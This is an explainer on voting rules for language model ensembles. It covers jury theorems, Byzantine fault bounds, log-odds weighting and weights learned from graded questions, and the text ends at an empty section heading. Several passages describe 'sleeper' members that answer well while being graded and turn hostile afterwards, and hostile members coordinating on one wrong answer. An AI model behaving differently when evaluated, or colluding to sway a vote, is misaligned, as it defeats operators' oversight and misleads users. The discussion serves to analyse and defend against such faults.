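# Weighted and equal-weight voting in language model ensembles with faulty members

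## Model ensembles, votes and faulty members

A language model ensemble is a group of language models that answer the same question, and a rule that combines their answers into one. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and write text in reply. Engineers combine several models so that when one makes a mistake and the others do not, the others can outvote it. The members of an ensemble may be different models from different companies, or copies of one model run separately with some randomness in each run.

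The simplest rule counts every vote equally. Other rules give more weight to members that the operator has reason to trust. Weighting can help because models differ in quality, but a faulty member does more harm with a large weight than with an equal vote. Whether weights help therefore depends on how they are set and on which faults the ensemble faces.

Voting is one of several ways to use multiple language models together. In *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) sort ensembles by when the models are combined. A router can pick one model before any of them answers. An ensemble can also combine the models' predictions piece by piece as the text is generated, or wait until each model has finished its answer and then combine the results by a rule, such as a vote. Chen and colleagues distinguish these ensembles from model merging, which blends the parameters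 of several models into one new model, and from collaboration, in which models take on different roles and exchange messages.

### Two ways to count

Suppose a property manager asks seven models whether a lease lets the tenant sublet without the landlord's consent. The right answer is no. Four models answer no and three answer yes.

Write *n* for the number of members and $a_i$ for the answer of member *i*. Let $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ equal 1 if member *i* named the answer *a*, and 0 if it did not. The equal-weight vote picks

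$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

which is just the answer that most members named. With two options this is majority voting. With more it is plurality voting, since the winner may have fewer than half of the votes. The lease question comes out as no, by four to three.

The weighted vote attaches a number $w_i$, the weight, to each member and picks the answer with the largest total:

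$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a].$$

If two of the models that answered yes have weight 2 and all the others have weight 1, yes has a total of 5 and no has 4, so the same seven answers produce the opposite result from an equal-weight vote. Only the ratios between weights matter, so doubling every weight doesn't change the result. When all the weights are equal, the rule is the same as a simple majority vote, which is why Georgiou (2015), in *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms*, treats weighted majority rules as an extension of simple majority.

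### What can be wrong with a member

A model that is right 80% of the time is not broken when it makes an occasional error, and ensembles exist to absorb such errors. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, Schneider's 1990 tutorial on computer systems that survive failures, defines a component as faulty once its behaviour no longer fits its specification. By that standard, the 80% model's occasional errors are not faults, but the model would be faulty if it gave wrong answers all day.

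A persistent fault stays with the same member and is already present when the operator sets the weights. It may come from a weak model, a botched prompt or bad training data. The operator can detect and respond to it by measuring each member's accuracy on graded questions, which have known answers. A sleeper is a member that answers well while the operator sets the weights and turns hostile afterwards, perhaps because an attacker has waited for the right moment. The graded questions therefore don't reveal it in time for the operator to respond.

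Hostile members try to produce a wrong result, and several of them may coordinate. In distributed computing, faults without any restriction are called Byzantine. Schneider's definition covers arbitrary and malicious behaviour and explicitly includes collusion. These categories overlap, since a sleeper is a hostile member that waits before misbehaving, and a hostile member that misbehaves from the start has a persistent fault.

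Papers differ in which members they call Byzantine. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies the word both to members that follow the procedure but answer badly and to adversarial members that can do anything, on the grounds that other members cannot tell the two apart. One of its test groups has seven members: four strong models, two weak ones and one adversary. The strong model (GPT-4o mini) initially answered about 80% of mathematics problems correctly and the weak one (GPT-3.5 Turbo) about 25%, though both models are now old. "Three of seven members are Byzantine" can therefore mean one attacker and two models that are poor at mathematics.

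### The jury theorem

The classical reason to expect anything from a vote is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives, there are two options, one of them correct, and the voters satisfy two assumptions. Their chances of being right are independent of one another, and each voter is right with the same probability *p*, which exceeds one half. Then the probability that the majority is right grows with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. For *n* voters it is

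$$P_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Adding two voters to an odd-sized group changes the outcome only if the majority led by a single vote. The newcomers then correct a wrong majority if both are right, or overturn a right one if both are wrong. The probabilities of these two cases are in the ratio *p* to 1 − *p*, where *p* is each voter's accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows because the newcomers correct a wrong majority four times as often as they overturn a right one.

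Models that never communicate can still lack independence, because anything that misleads several of them at once, such as a gap in common training data, can correlate their errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) gives a small real example with three versions of a classifier for speakers at city council meetings, all built on the same underlying model. Their accuracies were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 94.3% of the time, but the measured figure was 87.7%. The paper calls this consistent with the Condorcet jury theorem under weak positive correlation. That seems generous, because the vote gained one percentage point over the best member, while independent errors would have produced a gain of nearly eight.

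The competence assumption can fail on particular questions even when a model's average accuracy is good. If the model is right less than half the time on a question, adding votes makes the majority less likely to be right. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course*, studies repeated calls to one model, where each question has its own probability of a right answer. In one of Liu's examples, a single call is right with probability 0.8 on 60% of questions and 0.3 on the other 40%, so it is right 60% of the time on average. A majority of five or seven calls is right about 63% of the time. With more calls, accuracy falls back towards 60%, because the majority is right on nearly all the easy questions and wrong on nearly all the hard ones. Liu also cites a test on multiple-choice physics questions in which the voting accuracy of GPT-3.5 first rose and then fell as the number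 of calls grew.

### Seven members, each right 80% of the time

Suppose seven independent members vote on questions with two options, and each member is right with probability 0.8 on every question. The group is right when at least four members are. The probabilities of exactly four, five, six and seven right answers are 0.115, 0.275, 0.367 and 0.210, which add up to 0.967. The group therefore errs on about one question in thirty, compared with one in five for a single member.

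The next case replaces some of these members with ones that are always wrong. This is the worst a hostile member can do on a two-option question, since there is only one wrong answer.

| Members always wrong | Honest members | Right votes needed | Probability that the group is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 4 of 7 | 0.967 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.901 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.737 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.410 |

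The group always needs four correct votes, but each additional faulty member leaves one fewer honest member to provide them. If two members are always wrong, asking a single honest member would be more accurate than taking a vote, and if three are always wrong, even a coin toss would be more accurate than the vote.

Majority voting is often said to let seven members tolerate three faults. This is true if the tolerance of a vote means the largest number of hostile members that cannot win when all other members agree on the right answer, whichever members turn hostile. Seven equal votes then have a tolerance of three, because four beats three. But all four honest members must be right, which happens with probability 0.8⁴, or 0.410, when each is 80% accurate.

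The condition was harmless in the setting the claim comes from, because Schneider's components are copies of one deterministic program, and working copies that process the same requests in the same order produce the same output. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, the 1982 paper that gave Byzantine faults their name, Lamport, Shostak and Pease wrote that majority voting achieves reliability on the assumption that all nonfaulty processors will produce the same output. There is no such guarantee for language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) contains a version of the voting guarantee for them: if a strict majority of the models give the right answer on every small variation of an input, then so does the vote. This is correct but adds little to its premise. Schneider also pointed out that the number of faults a system tolerates is unrelated to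 the reliability of its components.

If three members are always wrong and the four honest members are each 95% accurate, the group's accuracy is 81.5%. The honest members would each need to be right about 99.2% of the time to match the healthy ensemble's 96.7%.

### More than two options

Suppose the property manager instead asks how many months' notice the tenant must give, a question with many possible wrong answers. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic democracy*, extended the jury theorem to such plurality votes. The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even if it gets less than half of the total, and honest mistakes tend to scatter over the wrong answers.

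When members' wrong answers are scattered, a group's vote can be right much more often than any one member. In the extreme case where no two honest mistakes coincide, two right votes are enough to win, so a group of seven members who are each right half the time is right with probability 0.945 (with ties settled at random). If three of the seven are always wrong, each with a different wrong answer, the probability falls to 0.723. If those three are hostile and agree beforehand on the same wrong answer, it falls to 0.188, because the four honest members must all be right to outvote them, and three right votes only tie.

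Hostile members gain from coordinating on one wrong answer only when a question has more than two options, because with two options all wrong votes coincide anyway. Extra options do not weaken a vote in general, however. When two of the seven members are always wrong and the other five are again right 80% of the time, with four options and honest mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the group is right with probability 0.927 if the two faulty members name different wrong answers and 0.878 if they name the same one. Both figures are higher than the 0.737 of the two-option case, in which every honest mistake adds a vote to the attackers' answer.

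*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), which describes a design for business software that relies on majority votes among models, explicitly assumes that errors scatter. When several members err, it takes the probability that they all give the same wrong answer to be at most one divided by the number of wrong answers available. That may be reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but it fails for hostile members because they can agree on a wrong answer every time.

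### Who counts the votes

In all these examples, a trusted counter outside the ensemble collects the answers and counts them correctly. This counter is usually an ordinary program of a few lines. With a trusted counter, a hostile member can only cast one bad vote. If *f* members are hostile and all the others agree on the right answer, that answer wins as long as the others outnumber the hostile members, which requires at least 2*f* + 1 members in total. Schneider gives the same bound for a system that runs copies of a program and takes the majority output as its own.

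Without a trusted counter, the members have to reach agreement by exchanging messages. Lamport and colleagues described this as a problem for generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan, although some of them are traitors. They proved that, with ordinary messages, no procedure works with *m* traitors unless there are at least 3*m* + 1 generals, essentially because a traitor can send different messages to different generals. A group of seven can therefore withstand three hostile members with a trusted counter, but only two without one. If the generals can sign their messages in a way that nobody can forge, the loyal generals can reach agreement however many traitors there are.

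Agreement does not guarantee a right answer, however. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a few traitors from pushing the loyal generals into a bad plan, so they used a majority vote. They reasoned that a few traitors can tip the vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be called bad. That reasoning may work for generals, but it fails when a question has only one right answer, such as whether a lease permits subletting. If the honest members of an ensemble are narrowly divided on such a question, hostile votes can tip the result to the wrong answer.

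The two bounds are easy to confuse, as Patel and colleagues do. They give 3*f* + 1 for malicious faults and 2*f* + 1 for crashes, then treat language model errors as crashes to claim the smaller number. But a mistaken member still votes, unlike a crashed one. In the 80% example, three crashed members leave four working ones, whose majority is right with probability 0.896 if a coin settles ties. If the three are instead always wrong, the probability falls to 0.410. The design can work with 2*f* + 1 members, but this is because a central program counts the votes.

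Patel and colleagues calculate that five members, each with a 5% error rate, reduce the group's error rate to roughly 0.1%. If one of the five is always wrong on a two-option question, the group's error rate rises to 1.4%. If two are always wrong, it rises to 14%.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes using groups of language models to check changes to computer infrastructure, raises another concern about the 3*f* + 1 bound: models from one family may fail together. Such failures don't invalidate the bound, since it covers any *f* faults, including coordinated ones, but they give the operator less reason to be confident that no more than *f* members will fail. If seven members are copies of a model with one serious flaw, all seven can be faulty at once.

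### Disagreement that users can see

Some systems show their users every vote along with the winner. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, ask what such a user would see in the ideal case, with two options and independent members of equal accuracy. They count a group as visibly split when each side has at least two votes, so that a lone dissenter does not qualify. For *n* ≥ 4 members of accuracy *p*, with *q* = 1 − *p*, the probability of a visible split is

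$$P_{\text{vis}} = 1 - q^{\,n-1}(np + q) - p^{\,n-1}(nq + p).$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one member is right and that at most one is wrong. As *n* grows, both terms vanish and a split becomes nearly certain, however accurate the members are. Seven members that are each right 80% of the time split visibly on 42.3% of questions, although their majority is right on 96.7%. With twenty members that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right on more than 99.999% of questions, but the user sees a split on about 61%.

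As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority and the probability of a visible split both approach 1, and Sasahara and colleagues compare how fast. If each member's accuracy is at least 4/5, a correct majority is more probable than a visible split at every group size. Below 4/5, a split eventually becomes more probable, first with 14 members at 70% accuracy and with 6 at 60%. These results come from an idealized model, not an experiment on users. They also apply to accuracy on a given question, and an average of 70% over easy and hard questions can give quite different results from 70% on each.

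A split vote is still informative, because the probability that the majority is right depends on the size of the margin. If both answers were equally plausible beforehand, each additional vote in the margin multiplies the odds in favour of the majority by *p*/*q*, which is 4 for members that are right 80% of the time. A five-to-two majority is therefore right with probability 0.985. A four-to-three majority is right with probability 0.8, no better than a single member, and votes that close occur on about 14% of questions.

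A split does not show that any member is faulty, since even a healthy ensemble splits on 42.3% of questions. Members that share mistakes will usually split less often but be wrong together more often. The rate of splits over many questions is informative, though. With one of the seven members always wrong, the group splits visibly on about 74% of questions, and with two, on more than 99%.

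## The best weights when each model's accuracy is known

When all members are equally accurate, each extra vote in the majority's margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by the same factor. When members differ in accuracy, each vote has its own factor, and the best weights follow from these factors. In practice the operator must estimate each member's accuracy, usually from graded questions. This section assumes those estimates are perfect, to show what weighting could achieve.

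### From Bayes' rule to a weight

Return to the lease that may or may not allow subletting. Suppose that yes and no are equally plausible before anyone votes, that member *i* is right with probability $p_i$ whichever answer is correct, and that the members err independently. Let *A* be the set of members that answer yes and *B* the set that answer no. If the right answer is yes, everyone in *A* is right and everyone in *B* is wrong, so the probability of exactly these votes is

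$$\prod_{i \in A} p_i \prod_{i \in B} (1-p_i).$$

If the right answer is no, the two sets trade places and the probability is

$$\prod_{i \in A} (1-p_i) \prod_{i \in B} p_i.$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds after the votes equal the odds before them times the ratio of these two probabilities. The odds before were even, so

$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{votes})} = \prod_{i \in A} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \Bigg/ \prod_{i \in B} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

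Each vote thus multiplies the odds of the answer it names by the member's own odds of being right. That factor is 9 for a member with 90% accuracy and 1.5 for one with 60%. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and yes is the more probable answer exactly when

$$\sum_{i \in A} w_i > \sum_{i \in B} w_i, \qquad w_i = \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

This is a weighted vote, and $w_i$ is the log-odds weight. (The weights below use natural logarithms, but any base gives the same vote.)

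No rule that uses only the votes, whether it weights them differently or does something more complicated, can be right more often than the log-odds vote. The log-odds vote picks the more probable answer for every possible pattern of votes, so a rule that picks a different answer for some pattern cannot be more accurate there.

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). In *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) present it as a corollary of Bayes' theorem and cite earlier versions from other fields. One is William Pierce's 1961 dissertation on making digital systems reliable through redundancy, so engineers had the formula two decades before economists applied it to committees.

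Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, drop the assumption of even odds by adding a constant to the comparison for the prior odds, and they add another for the costs of the two mistakes. If nine in ten of a landlord's leases forbid subletting, "no" starts with a lead of log 9, or 2.197, which equals one more vote from a 90% member. If a wrong "yes" also costs four times as much as a wrong "no", the lead grows by log 4, or 1.386. The members' weights stay the same. When the lead exceeds the sum of all the weights, no pattern of votes can overturn it, so there is no need to poll the members.

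### More than two options

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give the corresponding weight for language models that choose among *K* options. The argument runs as before, with one addition. A member that is wrong with probability $1-p_i$ now spreads its errors over *K* − 1 wrong options, so it names any particular one with probability $(1-p_i)/(K-1)$. Comparing the options by Bayes' rule then gives

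$$w_i = \log \frac{(K-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i},$$

which reduces to the log-odds weight when *K* is 2. Ai and colleagues prove that, with independent errors, the vote with these weights is the best possible way to combine the answers. That weighted votes remain optimal beyond two options was already known: Georgiou (2015), in *Elements of Game Theory*, credits the extension to Ben-Yashar and Paroush.

The assumption that errors are spread evenly seems strong, since models choose some wrong options more often than others. Ai and colleagues obtain the even spread by shuffling the options before each question, so that over many questions a wrong vote is equally likely to land on any of the wrong labels. This works only if the order of the options doesn't affect a model's answers. On one two-option dataset, they found that GPT-3.5 Turbo chose option A 76% of the time and a small Qwen model 21%, while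 GPT-4o was close to 50%. Shuffling also can't help when several members tend to choose the same wrong option, because their errors then coincide whatever the option's label, and the independence assumption fails.

Adding answer options brings the ratio of the weights closer to 1. With two options, members that are right 90% and 60% of the time have weights of 2.197 and 0.405, a ratio of about 5.4. With four options, the weights are 3.296 and 1.504, a ratio of about 2.2. Honest mistakes scatter over the wrong answers, so even weak members provide good evidence when they agree. As *K* grows, the term log(*K* − 1), which is the same for every member, dominates the weights, and the weighted vote approaches a plurality vote.

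A simulation by Ai and colleagues fits this pattern. It has four independent members, right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and the weights use these true accuracies. With two options, the optimal vote was right on 91.4% of questions and the equal-weight vote on 85.1%. The difference was smaller with four options (94.9% against 92.6%) and with ten (96.8% against 95.5%). In the two-option case, the optimal vote is only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the best member, because the other three can outvote it only when all three disagree with it.

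### Equal, zero and negative weights

If all members are equally accurate and better than chance, the best rule is the equal-weight vote. This is the case in Condorcet's theorem, and it also covers repeated calls to a single model if the calls err independently. Weighting can therefore improve on an equal-weight vote only when the operator can tell better members from worse ones.

A member whose accuracy is at chance, 1/*K*, gets weight zero because its vote is no more informative than a random guess. Since chance depends on the number of options, the same accuracy can be useful on one kind of question and harmful on another. A model that is right 40% of the time has weight −0.405 with two options and 0.693 with four.

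A member that is less accurate than chance gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it names. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right only 10% of the time has weight −2.197, and its yes counts the same as a no from a model that is right 90% of the time. A model known to be wrong every time would have an infinite negative weight, and the operator could answer every question correctly by reversing its answer. With more options, a negative vote is less helpful because it lowers the total of one option without favoring any one of the others. An option that no member named has a total of zero and can win if all the named options have negative totals.

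Ai and colleagues suggest leaving out members that perform below chance. This discards information, but it avoids negative weights, which do harm as soon as a member starts answering well.

### Seven members of unequal accuracy

Suppose that the questions have two options and the members' errors are independent. Two of the seven members are each right 90% of the time, and the other five are each right 60% of the time. The best weights are then 2.197 for each strong member and 0.405 for each weak one.

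The five weak members together have a weight of 2.027, less than that of one strong member. If the two strong members agree, they therefore win whatever the others answer. If they disagree, their weights cancel and the majority of the five weak members decides. That majority is right when at least three of the five are, which has probability 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683. The log-odds vote is therefore right with probability

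$$0.9^2 + 2(0.9)(0.1)(0.683) = 0.810 + 0.123 = 0.933.$$

The equal-weight vote needs at least four of the seven members to be right. If both strong members are right, at least two of the five weak members must be too. That number rises to three if only one strong member is right and four if neither is.

| Strong members that are right | Probability of this case | Equal-weight vote right in this case | Log-odds vote right in this case |
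|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.913 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.337 | 0 |
| All cases | 1 | 0.866 | 0.933 |

Weighting cuts the error rate in half, from 13.4% to 6.7%. The equal-weight vote is less accurate than a single strong member. The two rules disagree on only 7.4% of questions, those where the strong members agree and at least four weak members oppose them. The strong pair is right on about 95% of these. Even when all five weak members oppose the pair, the odds that the pair is right are 81 to 7.6, or more than ten to one.

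Grofman and colleagues used a smaller version of this example, with two members at 90% and three at 60%. The equal-weight vote is then right with probability 0.877 and the log-odds vote with probability 0.927. Adding two more 60% members lowers the accuracy of the equal-weight vote to 0.866 but raises that of the log-odds vote to 0.933. With the correct weights, adding an independent member can never reduce accuracy, because the log-odds vote is at least as accurate as the rule that ignores the new member.

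An operator could also drop some of the weak members and count the rest equally. An equal vote among the two strong members and one weak one is right with probability 0.918, which recovers most of the gain from weighting. But it's hard to say in general how many members to keep. *Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules* (Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir, 2008) compares equal-weight votes among the best one, three, five and so on, and proves that they can come out in any order of accuracy, depending on the members. For example, the best three may beat both the best one and the best five, and the best seven may beat them all.

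How much do weak members add in a large group? Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show that the error rate of the log-odds vote is at most $e^{-\Phi/2}$, where

$$\Phi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(p_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) w_i.$$

They also prove a lower bound, and the two bounds imply that the error rate goes to zero if and only if Φ grows without limit. A member with 90% accuracy adds 0.879 to Φ. A member with 60% accuracy adds 0.041, about one twenty-second as much, although its weight is more than a sixth of the 90% member's. The upper bound is of little use for small ensembles. In the seven-model example, it guarantees an error rate below 38%, while the true rate is 6.7%.

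### Different weights, same vote

Changing the weights affects the result only if it changes which groups of members can outvote the rest, so the exact weights matter less than one might expect from the formula. In the seven-model example, suppose each weak member has one vote and each strong member has more than one.

| Votes per strong member | Weak members needed to outvote an agreeing strong pair | Accuracy |
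|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.866 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.925 |
| 3 or more | impossible | 0.933 |

The switches occur at 1.5 and 2.5 votes per strong member. The log-odds weights correspond to about 5.4 votes, but 3 votes or 100 would produce the same winner on every question. Doubling the strong members' votes gives most of the benefit. An operator who knows which members are strong, but only roughly how strong, therefore loses little or nothing in this example.

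Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, likewise point out that in the five-member example, weights of 0.26 for each strong member and 0.16 for each weak one define the same rule as weights of 0.47 and 0.02. Berend and colleagues report that five members ranked by accuracy have only seven different weighted voting rules, which range from the equal-weight vote to a rule that always follows the best member.

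With three members and positive weights, those two extremes are the only possibilities, ties aside. Either one weight is larger than the other two together and its owner always wins, or any two members outvote the third. Take accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The majority is right if the strong member and at least one weak member are right, or if both weak members are right and the strong one is wrong:

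$$0.9\,(1 - 0.4^2) + 0.1\,(0.6^2) = 0.756 + 0.036 = 0.792.$$

The best member is right with probability 0.9. The log-odds vote always follows that member, because its weight of 2.197 exceeds the weak members' combined weight of 0.405 + 0.405. The weak members would each need to be right more than 75% of the time for a vote among the three to be more accurate than the best member alone.

The general condition for two options and members above chance is that one member should decide alone when its weight exceeds the sum of all the others. In terms of odds,

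$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} > \prod_{j=2}^{n} \frac{p_j}{1-p_j}.$$

One member's vote should decide the result alone if that member is right more than about 92% of the time and the six others are each right 60% of the time. In the seven-model example, where one of the six others is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 98.6%. The threshold rises steeply with more answer options, because six weak members that independently choose the same answer out of four are very unlikely to be wrong. For four options and six others at 60%, Ai and colleagues' version of the condition requires an accuracy of 99.96%.

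Shapley and Grofman illustrate how suddenly the best rule can change. With accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third member should decide alone, but if the first member improves to 0.65, the best rule is an equal-weight vote. The log-odds weights of the other two members stay the same, because a member's weight depends only on its own accuracy. The operator of an ensemble can therefore add or replace a model without recalculating the other weights, although the other models' influence on the result may change a great deal.

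### When accuracy is not enough

All of this assumes that the models' errors are independent, which knowing their accuracies does not guarantee. Variation in question difficulty is enough to make errors cluster. Ai and colleagues give an extreme example in which two models always answer easy questions correctly and each toss a coin on hard ones. If 30% of questions are hard, each model is right 85% of the time. Both are right on 77.5% of questions, compared with 72.3% if their errors were independent.

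Weighted voting can remain optimal under this kind of dependence. Ai and colleagues give each member an ability $\beta_i$ and each question an easiness α, and assume that the member's best weight on that question is $\alpha\beta_i$. Since α is the same for all members, it doesn't affect which answer wins, so the weights $\beta_i$ are optimal on both easy and hard questions. But they also assume that α and every $\beta_i$ are positive, so every member does better than chance on every question. This excludes questions that mislead most of the ensemble.

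Liu's example includes such questions. It uses repeated calls to one model, which is right with probability 0.8 on easy questions and 0.3 on hard ones. All calls have the same weight, so the log-odds vote is a majority vote. But if there are two options, an operator who knew both probabilities could do much better. A split near 80 to 20 would indicate an easy question, and a split near 70 to 30 would indicate a hard one, where the minority answer is right.

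Shapley and Grofman describe a case in which the optimal rule reverses unanimous votes. One of three members is certain to be wrong, perhaps because an opponent has deceived or bribed it, but nobody knows which one. The other two are each right with probability 0.9, independently of each other. Every member then has the same accuracy, 0.6, and a majority vote is right with probability 0.81. But a unanimous vote is always wrong, because it includes the corrupted member. Following two-to-one majorities and reversing unanimous votes raises the accuracy to 0.82, and no choice of weights can reproduce that rule.

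Dependence between errors also affects which models to include. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that if errors are independent and the operator can use only *k* models, the *k* most accurate are the best choice. They then show how this rule fails when models share mistakes. On one medical question, a group of GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% gave the wrong answer, while a group from several companies with an average of 72% got it right.

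## Learning weights from graded answers

To use the log-odds formula, the operator needs an estimate of each member's accuracy, and graded questions provide one. A member that gets *k* of *m* questions right has an estimated accuracy of $\hat p = k/m$ and an estimated weight of

$$\hat w = \log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \log\frac{k}{m-k}.$$

This plug-in weight uses the estimated accuracy in place of the true accuracy. It relies on the assumption that members will answer later questions as they answered the graded ones, which fails for a member that behaves well only while the operator is grading it.

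### Sampling error

Suppose the property manager tests each model on 25 lease questions that a lawyer has already answered. A member that is right 80% of the time will get 20 right on average, and the standard error of its measured accuracy is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/25} = 0.08$, or 8 percentage points. Its true weight is 1.386. Its estimated weight is 0.94 if it scores one standard error low (18 right) and 1.99 if it scores one standard error high (22 right), so a difference of four answers more than doubles the estimate.

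The error is larger on the high side because the log-odds curve gets steeper towards 100%. For the same reason, the weights of the best members are the hardest to estimate. The standard error of an estimated weight is roughly $1/\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}$, which for 25 questions is 0.5 at 80% accuracy, 0.67 at 90% and 2 at 99%. A member with 99% accuracy makes on average one mistake in a hundred questions, so a short test gives almost no information about how rare its mistakes are. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

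A member with a perfect score gets infinite weight, so its vote alone decides every question. A member that is 90% accurate has a 7% chance of a perfect score on 25 questions. On only five questions, a member that is 60% accurate has an 8% chance. Among five such members, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is one in three.

Errors in the measured accuracies can reduce the gain from weighting. In the example with two members at 90% and five at 60%, the correct weights give an accuracy of 0.933, compared with 0.866 for the equal-weight vote. Suppose the test measures one strong member at 84% and the other at 96%, each one standard error off, and measures the weak members correctly. When the strong members agree, they still decide the vote. When they disagree, their weights should cancel and leave the decision to the weak members, but the member measured at 96% now has a lead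 of 1.52, which the weak members can overturn only if they are unanimous. The group's accuracy falls to 0.906, losing about two-fifths of the gain over the equal-weight vote.

### How many graded questions are enough

Berend and Kontorovich bound the error rate of a vote with plug-in weights. Choose a tolerated weight error ε, smaller than both 5 and 2Φ/*n*, and a small probability δ. Suppose each member *i* has answered at least

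$$m_i \ge \frac{3}{\tilde\varepsilon^{2}\,\min(p_i,\,1-p_i)}\,\log\frac{4n}{\delta}, \qquad \tilde\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt{4\varepsilon+1}-1}{4},$$

graded questions. Then

$$P(\text{the vote is wrong}) \le \delta + \exp\!\left(-\frac{(2\Phi-\varepsilon n)^2}{8\Phi}\right),$$

where Φ is the same measure of the ensemble's combined quality as before. In words, with enough graded questions every weight is within ε of its true value, except with probability δ. The errors can then shift the margin of the vote by at most ε*n*. As the tests get longer, ε and δ can shrink to zero, and the bound returns to the $e^{-\Phi/2}$ that holds for known accuracies.

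The condition is of little practical use for a small ensemble. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the seven-member example requires about 90,000 graded questions for each strong member and 23,000 for each weak one, and this guarantees only an error rate below 57%, while the true rate with perfect weights is 6.7%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is mainly useful for showing how the required number of questions grows. That number is inversely proportional to the probability of a member's rarer outcome, whether right or wrong, but increases only with the logarithm of the number of members.

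This bound also depends on the true accuracies, which the operator doesn't know. Berend and Kontorovich therefore give a version that uses test results alone. Set $\delta = \sum_i 1/\sqrt{m_i}$ and check whether

$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_{i}(\hat p_i-\tfrac12)\,\hat w_i\Big) \le \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

The probability that the ensemble passes this check and then votes wrongly is at most δ. If the ensemble fails, the operator should abstain or use more cautious weights. To get δ down to 0.1 with seven members, each member must answer 4,900 graded questions. Even then, the example ensemble would most likely fail, because its Φ is about a third of the required value.

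For short tests they suggest the weight $\hat p - \tfrac12$, which is always finite. It gives a 90% member four times the weight of a 60% member, instead of 5.4 times, and produces the same winners in the seven-member example. Its weakness is that one nearly perfect member cannot outvote a crowd. They simulated five members with accuracies chosen to make this rule look as bad as possible, and plug-in weights did better than it from about 13 graded questions per member. When they instead drew each accuracy at random between 0 and 1, plug-in weights needed about 60 questions per member to do better, which surprised them.

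### Shrinkage toward equal weights

A third kind of weight beat both of these at every test length in the simulation with random accuracies. It treats each member as if it had already given *a* right and *b* wrong answers before the test:

$$\hat w = \log\frac{a+k}{b+m-k}.$$

Berend and Kontorovich derive it by assuming that members' accuracies come from a known beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which set the distribution's shape between 0 and 1. If that assumption is right, no other way of using the votes and test results is more accurate.

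If *a* and *b* are the same for every member, the formula pulls all the weights toward a common value. For example, if models of this kind are usually right about 70% of the time, the operator might set *a* = 14 and *b* = 6. These values count as much as 20 graded questions.

| Graded questions | Weight after a score of 60% | Weight after a score of 80% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 1.0 |
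| 5 | 0.754 | 0.944 | 1.3 |
| 25 | 0.595 | 1.128 | 1.9 |
| 250 | 0.436 | 1.341 | 3.1 |
| Plug-in weight, any number | 0.405 | 1.386 | 3.4 |

The rule is an equal-weight vote when there are no test results, and it approaches the plug-in rule as results accumulate. A perfect score on 25 questions gives a weight of 1.872, compared with infinity under the plug-in rule.

Shrinkage helps most when tests are short and the members are of similar quality, because most of the difference between their scores is luck. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows how little weighting may add in that situation. When the voters were different prompt templates, weighting each by its accuracy added an average of 2.2 points in settings where an equal-weight vote was right less than 30% of the time, and 1.2 points in the rest. The templates' accuracies also varied more in the harder settings,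 with a standard deviation that averaged 19% of the mean, against 7% in the rest. When the voters were repeated samples from a single prompt, weighting changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +1.8 points. All these figures overstate the benefit of weighting, because the weights were computed from the same questions that were used to measure accuracy.

Shrinkage hurts ensembles that have a real outlier. With *a* = 14 and *b* = 6, a member that gets all of five graded questions wrong still has a positive weight, 0.241. After 25 straight wrong answers, its weight is −0.795. An operator who suspects that a member is broken should test it for longer or choose smaller values of *a* and *b*.

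### When wrong weights do little harm

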